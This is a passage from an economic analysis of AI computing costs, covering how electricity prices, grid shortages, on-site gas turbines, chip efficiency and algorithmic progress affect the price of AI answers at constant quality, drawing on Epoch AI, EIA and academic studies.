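Higher energy prices also make hardware more expensive, by an amount that depends on the share of its price that goes to energy. In the H100 example, the server and its chips account for about 70% of the hourly cost. Suppose a tenth of their price ultimately paid for energy used in factories, mines and refineries. Doubling every energy price would then add 7% to the cost of computing through the hardware, on top of the 7% from the electricity bill.

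The energy used in manufacturing probably makes up less than a tenth of an AI chip's price. If NVIDIA keeps a margin close to the 60% guessed at in the previous section, more than half of what a customer pays for the chip is profit, which doesn't go toward the factory's energy bill. Higher manufacturing energy costs would also take a long time to affect the cost of computation, because owners pay nothing extra for the energy that went into chips they already own.

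### Countries where power is dear

Suppose electricity costs data centres 5 cents a kilowatt-hour in one country and 25 cents in another. With everything else in Epoch AI's model unchanged, the data centre costs $8.3 billion a year in the first country and $9.7 billion in the second, so the same calculations cost 17% more.

A 17% difference is small compared with the long fall in the cost of computation, but $1.4 billion a year matters to a company choosing between two sites. European investments have followed electricity prices. According to *From Chips to Grids*, a study by the European think tank interface, OpenAI paused its British data-centre project in April 2026, citing high electricity costs and uncertain regulation. The French AI company Mistral committed €1.2 billion to a site in Sweden, where electricity is relatively cheap and mostly low-carbon.

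Customers in a country with expensive electricity can buy their computing from somewhere cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, data takes about 50 milliseconds to travel the 10,000 kilometres from Texas to Tokyo, while a current model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Hardly anyone using a chatbot would notice the distance. Buying abroad doesn't help a government that wants the computers on its own soil. The European Union plans up to five publicly funded "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced processors each, and these will run on electricity bought at European prices.

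### The electricity in a chatbot reply

Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot's reply uses 0.6 watt-hours of electricity. At 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.005 cents, so a dollar pays for the electricity for about 20,000 replies. If electricity cost ten times as much, a dollar would still pay for about 2,000.

AI agents use substantially more energy than chatbots because they read more, generate more intermediate reasoning and write longer outputs. An agent that used a thousand times as much energy as a chatbot would need 0.6 kilowatt-hours for a task. That electricity costs 5 cents now and would cost 50 cents if energy prices rose tenfold. The increase would matter more for tasks that are worth less.

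### When an old chip stops paying for its power

An owner who has already bought a chip should keep running it as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Running it takes more electricity than the chip's own rating indicates. Epoch AI estimates that for each watt that goes to GPUs at peak operation, the rest of the server uses another 0.53 watts. Network switches and other computing equipment add 14% to that total, and cooling and power losses add 40% on top. The whole building therefore uses 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 watts for each watt that goes to the GPUs.

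Epoch AI based most of those figures on newer GB200 systems, but they are close enough for an H100. The H100 is rated at 700 watts but needs about 1.7 kilowatts in all. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour, electricity would have to reach $1.60 a kilowatt-hour, 19 times the price in the model, to cost as much as the chip earned. At the $1.70 rent of a year earlier, the break-even price would have been about $1 a kilowatt-hour.

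This treats the rent as fixed, which it wouldn't be for long. Newer chips do more work with each kilowatt-hour, and once there are enough of them, the owner of an old chip can't charge more per calculation than a new one costs in total. The old chip is then worth running only while electricity costs less than:

*p* = *K* / (*w*₁ − *w*₂)

Here *K* is the hourly capital cost of enough new hardware to replace one old chip, *w*₁ is the power the old chip needs, and *w*₂ is the power the replacement needs, both in kilowatts.

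For a model that uses 8-bit numbers, one B300 does the work of about 2.3 H100s. At the server prices in the previous section, *K* is about 82 cents an hour and replacing the H100s saves about half a kilowatt, so the break-even price is about $1.50 a kilowatt-hour. If the model works just as well with 4-bit numbers, one B300 can replace about seven H100s, because the H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. *K* then drops to 26 cents an hour, the power saving rises to 1.3 kilowatts, and the break-even price falls to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour.

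An electricity price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is high for American industry but possible, could make it worthwhile to scrap some working H100s. In 2026, however, the chip shortage gave owners reason to keep old chips, because new ones were hard to get and the old ones earned far more than the cost of their power.

### What happened to electricity prices in 2026

The war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused a global energy crisis in 2026. The October edition of the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts the average price of Brent crude oil at $96 a barrel for the year, up from $69 in 2025. Brent reached $131 on 15 September.

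This had very little effect on American electricity prices, because American power stations burn hardly any oil. Natural gas generates 40% of the country's electricity, and EIA expects the main American gas price to average $3.48 per million British thermal units (MMBtu) in 2026, slightly less than in 2025. In November it cut its 2027 forecast to $2.88, as Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (2026) reports.

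The EIA forecast that the average wholesale electricity price would rise by 11% for the year, to $52 a megawatt-hour, mainly because of extreme weather. That is an extra half a cent per kilowatt-hour. If Epoch AI's data centre paid the full increase, its total cost would rise by 0.4%.

The national average hides big differences between regions. EIA expects prices to fall by 23% in the Pacific Northwest and to rise by 41% on the PJM grid, which serves 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) blamed "rampant demand from data centers" for a 76% rise in PJM's prices in the first quarter.

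The figures come from PJM's independent market monitor. In Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026), the total cost of wholesale power rises from $77.78 a megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2025 to $136.53 a year later. The breakdown doesn't support Bloomberg's explanation very well:

| Part of the wholesale cost | Rise per megawatt-hour | Share of the rise |
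|---|---|---|
| Energy: the electricity itself | $42.90 | 73% |
| Capacity: payments to power stations for being available | $14.21 | 24% |
| Transmission | $0.94 | 2% |
| Other | $0.70 | 1% |

Data centres clearly affected the capacity payments. PJM sets these payments in advance auctions based on forecast demand. Monitoring Analytics blames forecast data-centre demand for uncompetitive results in three of these auctions. This is why Ostrovsky attributes only "up to a quarter" of the 76% to the data-centre boom.

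Most of the rise in the energy part came in winter. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the wholesale cost at $191 a megawatt-hour in January, when Winter Storm Fern hit, and $85 in March. By July, in hot weather, it was back up to $124. Over the first seven months, the cost was 46% higher than a year earlier.

A pricing rule also raised prices. When a power line reaches its limit and no power station can relieve it, PJM's system can apply a penalty price, normally $2,000 a megawatt-hour. These penalties caused 45% of the rise in energy prices in the first half of 2026, more than fuel did. PJM often triggers them by entering a limit lower than the line's real one, and Monitoring Analytics considers about 94% of those cases mistaken. Some overloads were real, as in Virginia's "Data Center Alley" for several hours on 26 May.

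The monitor estimates that from January to July, data centres added $10.48 a megawatt-hour through capacity payments, or 9% of the wholesale cost. That estimate leaves out their effect on energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026). The true figure is therefore higher than 9%, though nobody seems to know by how much.

Data centres don't always raise electricity prices for everyone else. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer helps to pay its fixed costs. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory which found that growing demand was associated with lower average retail prices at the state level. Several states with many data centres, including Virginia, had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. In 2026, however, PJM no longer had spare capacity.

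Even PJM's increase makes little difference to the cost of a calculation. If Epoch AI's data centre had to pay the full first-quarter rise of $58.75 a megawatt-hour all year, its electricity bill would go up by about $420 million and its total cost by 5%. Using the January to July figures, its total cost would go up by 3%.

### Can dear electricity stop the fall in cost?

The energy cost of one calculation is the price of a kilowatt-hour divided by the number of calculations a chip can do with it. That cost rises only if the price of electricity grows faster than chips' energy efficiency. The efficiency of AI chips in a fixed number format doubles every three years, so electricity prices would have to grow by more than 26% a year (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26).

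Electricity prices can easily rise by 26% in one year, as PJM's did, but they would have to rise that much every year to keep the energy cost of a calculation rising. Ten years of 26% growth would multiply the price by ten, taking the 8.34 cents in Epoch AI's model to about 84 cents. If PJM's wholesale cost kept rising by 46% a year, it would reach about $3,500 a megawatt-hour after a decade.

The record of American electricity prices shows no rise fast enough to cancel the gains in computing efficiency. By Ostrovsky's figures, the average price has stayed roughly flat since 2000 after correcting for inflation. The EIA expects the household price to rise from 16.5 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2024 to 18.7 cents in 2027, or 4% a year before inflation. That is well below the threshold even for programs that spend their time waiting for memory, where a smaller price rise would cancel the gains because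 memory bandwidth per watt has improved by only 19% a year.

If energy prices jump once and stay high, they only delay the fall in the cost of computation. Efficiency gains would bring the energy cost of a calculation back to where it was in three years if the price of electricity doubled, and in ten years if it rose tenfold. The total cost would recover much sooner, because most of it is hardware.

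The total cost can keep falling even as energy becomes a larger part of it. As the previous section showed, hardware performance per dollar has grown by 40% to 49% a year, depending on whether 4-bit speeds count. Energy efficiency has grown more slowly, at 26% a year. If these trends continue, electricity's share of the cost will grow.

The table starts with a cost of 100, of which 7 is electricity. It assumes that performance per dollar grows by 40% a year and energy efficiency by 26% a year for ten years.

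| | Electricity | Everything else | Total | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 7 | 93 | 100 | 7% |
| In ten years, same electricity price | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 18% |
| In ten years, doubled price | 1.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 30% |
| In ten years, tenfold price | 6.9 | 3.2 | 10.2 | 68% |

Even if electricity were ten times its present price, a calculation would cost about 90% less than it does today. But electricity would then make up two thirds of that cost, so a further 10% rise in its price would increase the cost of a calculation by about 7%, far more than it would now.

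The column for everything else is a bit optimistic, because it treats buildings and cooling equipment as getting cheaper as fast as chips. Their cost depends mainly on how many watts they have to handle, so their cost per calculation falls only as fast as energy efficiency improves. If buildings account for 18 of the original 93, as they roughly do in the H100 example, the total after ten years at today's electricity price would be about 5 instead of 3.9.

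The 26% growth can't last indefinitely either. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limits of present chip technology leaves room for about two more decades of it. After that, every lasting rise in electricity prices would permanently raise the energy cost of a calculation. If hardware stopped getting cheaper before then, as it did for many buyers in 2026, the total cost would hardly fall, even with cheap electricity.

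### Would dear energy make chips more efficient?

The British economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when something needed for production becomes relatively expensive, people try to invent ways of using less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. If this happens with chips, higher energy prices would make their energy efficiency improve faster than 26% a year, which would offset part of the added cost.

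The best-known test of whether energy prices affect invention is David Popp's 2002 study of American patents from 1970 to 1994. He found that when energy prices rose by 10%, inventors eventually took out about 3.5% more patents in fields such as solar energy and heat recovery. More than half of the effect came within five years. This is good evidence that inventors respond to energy prices, but the patents he studied weren't for computer chips, and more patents don't translate directly into more calculations per joule.

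The history of computing suggests that electricity prices have had little effect on efficiency gains. Efficiency grew fastest while engineers could keep cutting the voltage, and growth slowed when current leakage stopped them. Real electricity prices had little to do with either the fast growth or the slowdown, and American prices were flat during the about 14 years of progress in AI chips since 2010.

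Chip designers had other reasons to save energy. People want phones and laptops that run all day on a battery, so AMD worked hard to reduce the power its notebook chips use when idle. In data centres, the problem is heat. An ordinary rack of servers draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, while AI racks now draw 30 to 120, according to interface. Above about 30 kilowatts, air can't carry the heat away fast enough, and the operator has to pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. Even if electricity were free, a chip that wastes energy would have to run more slowly or need more elaborate cooling.

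Electricity prices are a weak incentive to make chips more efficient. A chip that needed half as much energy for each calculation would save the owner of Epoch AI's data centre about $300 million a year in electricity, or 3.5% of the total cost. If the site's power supply is capped, the same chip would let the owner do twice as many calculations there, which is worth billions of dollars to an owner with enough customers and enough money to buy the chips. A shortage of power therefore probably does more than a high price to encourage efficient chips.

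Operators can also respond without new technology, by running their chips more slowly, which often saves energy per calculation. This isn't worthwhile while hardware costs over ten times as much as the electricity it uses. It might become worthwhile if electricity cost ten times what it does today, in which case the 63% increase would be a slight overestimate.

### When there is no more power to buy

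In July 2026, PJM's auction for capacity from mid-2028 to mid-2029 reached the maximum price federal regulators allow, $325 per megawatt per day (PJM 2026). At that price, a data centre with a peak draw of 1,400 megawatts, about what Epoch AI's would need with its cooling on a hot day, would pay $166 million a year. This is 2% of its total cost, and the ordinary electricity tariff already covers some of this charge.

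Yet the auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs to meet its reliability standard, which allows for one shortage in ten years. New power stations and improvements to old ones added only 525 megawatts, less than half of what that one data centre would draw. PJM had fallen 6,517 megawatts short in the previous auction, and it blamed an "unprecedented surge in data center load" and delays in global supply chains.

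In a shortfall, PJM expects to run the grid with thinner reserves, which makes blackouts more likely but not certain. The price cap stops the auction from balancing supply and demand by charging more, and a higher price wouldn't produce a power station by next year anyway. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that state consumer advocates and the market monitor now want PJM to postpone its December auction until it takes data centres out of the demand forecast. They say that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars.

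According to EIA, most regions could cope if American electricity demand grew faster than expected, but prices in Texas would jump, and areas where supply fell too far behind could have rolling blackouts. Governments can also step in before that happens. Semafor's *US power demand to hit new highs on data center buildout* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the governor of Texas put new data-centre projects on hold, and EIA lowered its forecast of the state's demand.

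The limits are tighter in smaller countries. Epoch AI expects AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US power generation, but around 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. According to interface, a large new customer in much of Europe has to wait years for a grid connection.

Waiting for power is expensive. Apart from electricity, Epoch AI's data centre costs about $7.9 billion a year, and the owner has to pay nearly all of that even if the machines are off. A month with the equipment installed but no power would therefore cost about $660 million, more than a year's electricity. Owners try not to buy chips before they have power for them, but then they lose the month's revenue instead.

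Many companies now generate their own electricity, usually from natural gas, instead of waiting for a grid connection. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, is starting on gas turbines at the site and will connect to the grid later. Elon Musk's company xAI used turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in Memphis in 122 days. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers which found that nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that can worsen respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. xAI's accounts don't include the cost of this pollution.

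Epoch AI assumes in its model that all the power comes from the grid, so the cost of on-site generation needs a separate estimate. According to Monitoring Analytics, gas-fired power stations burn about 8 MMBtu of gas per megawatt-hour. At the EIA's forecast gas price of $2.88 per MMBtu for 2027, the fuel would cost 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $160 million a year for the whole data centre.

The turbines cost more than the fuel. Suppose the owner pays $2,500 a kilowatt for 1,750 megawatts of turbines, enough to cover the peak of 1,400 megawatts with a quarter more in case of breakdowns. With the annual factor of 0.13 that Epoch AI uses for buildings, this comes to $570 million a year. Fuel and turbines together then cost $730 million a year, compared with $590 million for grid electricity, which raises the total cost of the data centre by less than 2%. If a shortage doubled the price of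 turbines, the increase would be about 8%. These figures are guesses and leave out maintenance, but the extra cost is small compared with that of a few months' delay. Companies that can get turbines therefore have good reason to buy them, although this means queuing for turbines instead of a grid connection.

The cost of expanding the grid is a reason to doubt models like Epoch AI's. *Power grids can't keep pace with AI data center boom* (Huang, 2026) reports complaints from people in the supply chain that most analysts count only the electricity a data centre consumes and leave out the cost of generating and transmitting it. This isn't quite fair to Epoch AI, which includes substations and uses a retail electricity price. That price normally covers the cost of power stations and lines, averaged over all users.

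New power stations and lines can cost much more than the average of those already there, and under many pricing rules other customers pay part of the difference. PJM's market monitor estimates that existing and expected demand from data centres has added $29.4 billion to the cost of PJM's last four capacity auctions, according to Utility Dive. Households and other businesses will pay a share of that, so the full cost of a calculation to society is higher than its cost to the data centre. If governments made data centres pay for all the capacity they need, the data centres would probably pay roughly what on-site gas power would cost them, which would add a few per cent to the cost of computing.

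Data centres could also ease the shortage by using less power when the grid is busiest. Grid operators need enough power stations for a few very hot or cold hours a year, and many stand idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports an estimate that if data centres cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, by partly shutting down at those peaks, the existing American grid would have room for 76 gigawatts more demand. In Epoch AI's data centre, losing 0.25% of the year's computing would cost about $21 million. PJM is working on rules that would let large customers connect sooner if they agree to cut back when the grid is short of power. Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, but training in particular needs high, steady power.

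## The price of an AI answer of a given quality

Scarce chips and dear power raise the cost of a calculation. The price of an AI answer also depends on how many calculations the model needs and how much the seller adds:

*price per answer* = *calculations per answer* × *cost per calculation* × *mark-up*

The mark-up here is the price divided by the cost of the computing, so it has to cover staff and training as well as profit.

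A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with each parameter it uses. If it uses 37 billion parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes about 74 trillion operations. An H100 running at 20% of its peak 16-bit speed does this work in about 0.37 seconds, which costs 0.028 cents at the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour. If the provider charges twice this cost, the customer pays 0.056 cents.

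Suppose the cost per calculation then halves, but the customer switches to a setting that makes the model reason at length and generate 10,000 tokens. The answer now costs five times as much.

### Three prices that move differently

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $37.50 per million tokens, averaged at a ratio of three input tokens to one output token. In February 2025 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and cost $0.18, according to data from Epoch AI. The price of matching GPT-4's score on MMLU had fallen about 200-fold in under two years.

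The price of the strongest models, however, rose. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of AI list prices, records a price of $150 per million input tokens for OpenAI's o1-pro, a model that reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4's input price had been $30 per million tokens.

Both comparisons use the price per token. Models can need very different numbers of tokens for the same answer, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did on the lottery problem, so a good measure of price at constant quality must also include the number of tokens used.

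### Five to ten times cheaper each year

*The Price of Progress* (2026), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculates what it cost to run each model through three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond contains very hard science questions, OTIS Mock AIME contains competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified requires the model to fix real faults in software.

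Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on each test, including reasoning tokens. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied these counts by the lowest price any provider charged, which they took from archived copies of a website run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

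They then regressed the logarithm of a test's cost on the model's score and the date. The coefficient on the date shows how much cheaper the test became each year at a given score. They converted scores to log-odds first, because going from 90% to 95% is much harder than going from 50% to 55%. The main estimate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Test | Models | Cost divided each year by | 90% interval |
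|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | All | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Open-weight only | 4.6 | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| Mathematics (AIME) | All | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Mathematics (AIME) | Open-weight only | 4.7 | 1.9 to 11.3 |
| Software (SWE-bench Verified) | All | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall each year. The evidence is fairly good for science and mathematics but weak for software, where the interval includes the possibility that costs rose.

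If the regression includes models that were already poor value on release, the price falls more slowly, by 3.8-fold a year for science, 7-fold for mathematics and 1.6-fold for software. Gundlach and colleagues think the developers of those models had other aims, such as speed. A customer who never switches models gains even less, because developers rarely change the price of a closed model after release. The researchers found only one such change in their data.

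How fast the cost falls also depends heavily on the level of performance. In the highest range of science scores, the cost fell 31-fold a year, and in the lowest only 1.7-fold. Better hardware alone accounts for most of a 1.7-fold fall. The price of a new ability seems to fall very quickly while other companies catch up with the first model to have it, and then not much faster than the price of chips.

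### Hardware, algorithms and competition

The fall in price could come from cheaper chips, from models that need fewer calculations, or from sellers accepting smaller margins. Outsiders can't see the margins of a company like OpenAI. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

If one company hosts an open-weight model and charges far more than the computing costs, another can host the same model and undercut it. The price should therefore stay close to the cost of the chips, and any fall in it should come from hardware and algorithms. Dividing that fall by the improvement in hardware leaves the contribution of algorithms, which here includes better training data and smaller models. Dividing the fall for models in general by the fall for open-weight ones gives the contribution of competition. On the published rates, the factors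 are:

| Yearly factor | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| More competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The hardware factor may be slightly too high. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of computing falls 30% a year, citing a data page by Rahman called "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year". If performance per dollar grows by 30%, the price falls by 23%, and the hardware factor is 1.3. Algorithms would then contribute a factor of about 3.5. That factor would be 3.1 with the 49% growth in performance per dollar that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, so the result is not very sensitive to this choice.

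The estimate is much more sensitive to the choice of models. If the regression includes every open-weight model, the cost of the science test falls only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than hardware improvements alone should have achieved. Taken literally, this would mean that algorithms got worse, which is hard to believe. But it does show that the threefold yearly fall applies to the models that offer the best value, not to AI models in general.

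Gundlach and colleagues also cite a measurement by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found that energy efficiency rose 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant, or about 1.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' own method assumes that hosts' margins on open-weight models stayed the same. If hosts started cutting prices to win customers, or paid less for chips as rents fell in 2025, some of the apparent gain from better algorithms came from those changes instead.

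Other evidence also suggests that competition mattered. Among models scoring 40% to 60% on the science test, closed models suddenly became cheaper but open ones did not. Du finds a break in the trend of list prices in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. OpenAI's market share fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% three years later.

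Du attributes practically all of the fall in cost to software and model design, and none of it to chips. But this estimate is a residual, the part of the fall that the measured inputs don't explain, so it would also include any cut in profit margins.

### Why Epoch AI found a faster fall

In 2025 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI reported that the price of an AI answer of a given quality was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. For each of six benchmarks, they picked a score that had once been a record, listed every later model that matched it at a new lowest price, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices.

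The 900-fold figure is a yearly rate. It assumes that the price, which fell about 60-fold in seven months, would have kept falling at that speed. In Epoch AI's data, the figure comes from four models that matched GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond. The first was GPT-4o itself, at $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, and the last was Microsoft's small Phi 4, at $0.12 that December.

In Epoch AI's best-known example, the price of matching GPT-4's score on the same science questions fell 40-fold per year. Each question has four options, so guessing would average 25%. GPT-4 scored 33%, so the example shows a fall in the price of doing only slightly better than guessing, which is worth little.

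Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower estimates. They count the tokens each model uses, their data leave out the unusual first years of the market, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The number of tokens probably explains only a small part of the gap. Epoch AI left out reasoning models. When it checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the test, the largest difference was between 400-fold and 200-fold a year. The later start doesn't explain the gap either, because Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024. When it dropped the earlier data, its median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year.

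The selection of models looks more important. Each of Epoch AI's trend lines starts at the price of a record-setting model, which tends to be high, and follows only the cheapest models that match its performance, sometimes with just four data points. Gundlach and colleagues pool dozens of models at all levels of performance. Their figure for the highest science scores, a 31-fold price drop per year, is much closer to Epoch AI's median.

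Prices may also have fallen more slowly since early 2025, when Epoch AI's data end. Du's index of how much quality a dollar buys roughly quadrupled during 2024 but grew only 3.5% the next year. However, Du's figures don't fit together very well. The index grows about ninefold from early 2023 to late 2025, yet Du also reports that cost at equal quality fell 99.3% over the same period, a factor of about 140. For a forecast, it is safer to assume that prices fall by a factor of five to ten a year, though even that range comes from only 20 months of data.

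### The best model gets dearer

In the same paper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The range is rough because only five to seven models set a record on each test in this period, but the cost clearly rose.

The two findings are compatible because they are about different models. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a test and costs $1 to run. A year later, a small model scores 50% for 15 cents, and a new best model scores 80% for $6. The price at constant quality has fallen by 85%, while the price of the best model has risen sixfold.

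A record-setting model can cost more to run than the one before it, even as the price of inference falls, when a small improvement takes a lot more computing. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a tenfold fall in the price of inference combined with a hundredfold increase in the inference needed for one more percentage point, which makes the new record model ten times as expensive to run as the previous one. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

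Some of the progress in AI has come from higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast scores rose with and without holding the cost of the test constant. At constant cost, scores among the best-value models rose about half as fast in science, 15% more slowly in mathematics and 19% more slowly in software. In mathematics, a model that cost 10 cents to run did about as well as a $1 model had done three months earlier.

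Which price matters depends on the customer. If a model is already good enough to sort a company's invoices, the company benefits as the price of that quality falls. But a company that always needs the strongest model, perhaps because its competitors have it, can face rising bills for years even as each ability gets cheaper.

### How an answer comes to need fewer calculations

The simplest way to lower the price of an answer of a given quality is to use a smaller model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9% on MMLU and cost $60 per million tokens in 2021. In September 2024, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about 3 billion parameters scored 64% and cost $0.08. The Llama model needs about 58 times fewer calculations per token than GPT-3, but its price is 750 times lower. The remaining 13-fold drop in price must come from cheaper chips, shorter number formats, better software and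 lower profit margins.

Small models have improved partly through distillation. A company runs a large model on a huge number of texts or questions, then trains a small model to reproduce its output. The small model can learn from complete worked answers, or from the probabilities that the large model assigns to each possible next token, which contain much more information than the correct token alone. Meta used larger Llama models to train the small ones this way.

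Developers also train small models on more text. For a fixed training budget, a particular balance between model size and amount of text gives the best model. The investment firm a16z wrote in 2024 that developers were giving small models far more text than that. Reaching a given quality this way takes more computing in training but less for each answer. If the extra training costs $20 million and makes a million tokens 50 cents cheaper to produce, it pays for itself after 40 trillion tokens.

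A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters at a time. Parts of its network consist of many blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which cuts the calculations 18-fold compared with using them all.

The other parameters still have to be in memory, and the chips have to pass data between experts, so a host with few customers benefits much less. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models offered the best value among medium-priced and expensive open-weight models, while ordinary models offered the best value at the lowest prices. They suggest that an expert stops being useful below a certain size. They warn that the mixture-of-experts models in their data tend to be newer and may be better for other reasons.

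Newer models can also reach an answer in fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) gives an example from Epoch AI's records. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini, on a high reasoning setting, used 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 got the same score on a low setting with 5 million. Computation may have fallen by less than the 88% drop in tokens, because a larger model does more calculations per token.

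### Batching and caching

Batching makes each calculation cheaper without changing how many an answer needs. To generate one token, a chip has to fetch every parameter the model uses from memory, which is slow. If the chip works on 100 customers' answers together, it can fetch each parameter once and use it 100 times. But customers may have to wait for the batch to fill, and each answer comes out more slowly.

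AI companies' price lists show how much this waiting is worth. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) gives the options for OpenAI's strongest public model:

| Service | Price compared with standard | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batch, for work that can wait | Half | $20 |
| Finished within eight hours | 40% less | $24 |
| Finished within two hours | 30% less | $28 |
| Standard | | $40 |
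| Fast | Double | $80 |
| Ultrafast, until February 2027 | Triple | $120 |

The fastest service costs six times as much as the cheapest for the same model, and OpenAI will double the ultrafast price in March 2027. A price index has to hold both speed and quality constant, or it will record a change in waiting time as progress.

When a model reads a text, it produces intermediate results for every token. With caching, the provider stores these results and can reuse them if the next request begins with the same text, instead of calculating them again. MapleHill Labs' *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists $8 per million tokens for new input, $10 for new input that OpenAI also stores, and $0.40 for input it has already stored.

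An AI agent working through a long task resends much of the same text at every step. If it sends 100,000 tokens of instructions and documents 20 times, the input costs $16 without caching. With caching, the input costs $1 the first time and 4 cents each of the other 19 times, for a total of $1.76.

Reusing earlier work can improve the result too. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models, describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The model scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the benchmark's standard software, and 99.9% for $19,000 with OpenAI's own software, which let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next.

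### Algorithmic progress in training

Researchers usually study algorithmic progress in training, where it means reaching the same ability with less computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better algorithms, data and training techniques as part of algorithmic progress.

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the best available at the time. Du gives a figure of 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations for GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI released in early 2025.

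Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote the same day that many of the models used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Only Anthropic knows the exact numbers. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so he doesn't think companies could stop buying chips.

Progress in training reduces the price of answers indirectly, by making models smaller. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a model's size grows with the square root of its training computation. If a developer can reach the same ability with a ninth of the computation, the model will have about a third as many parameters, and each token will take about a third as many calculations.

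Some recent progress has improved models without shrinking them. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The three versions were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Most of that gain must have come from the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Anthropic charged the same for versions 3.5 and 3.6, so customers paid nothing extra per token for at least the first improvement.

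Other gains from reinforcement learning raise the price of an answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were also about equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored 142.5 on the index and GPT-4o scored 127. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, three times GPT-4o's launch price, and o1's reasoning adds to the number of tokens. Kaplan can fairly call this algorithmic progress, since o1 does more with similar initial training, but the customer is partly paying for more computation.

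The gain from a better algorithm can also depend on how much hardware is available. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of 6 for very small models and 28 for models trained with a hundred times as much computation. The researchers extrapolate to a factor of 91 at the scale of the first Transformers in 2017. Companies would have gained much less from the new design if they had not bought more computing power.

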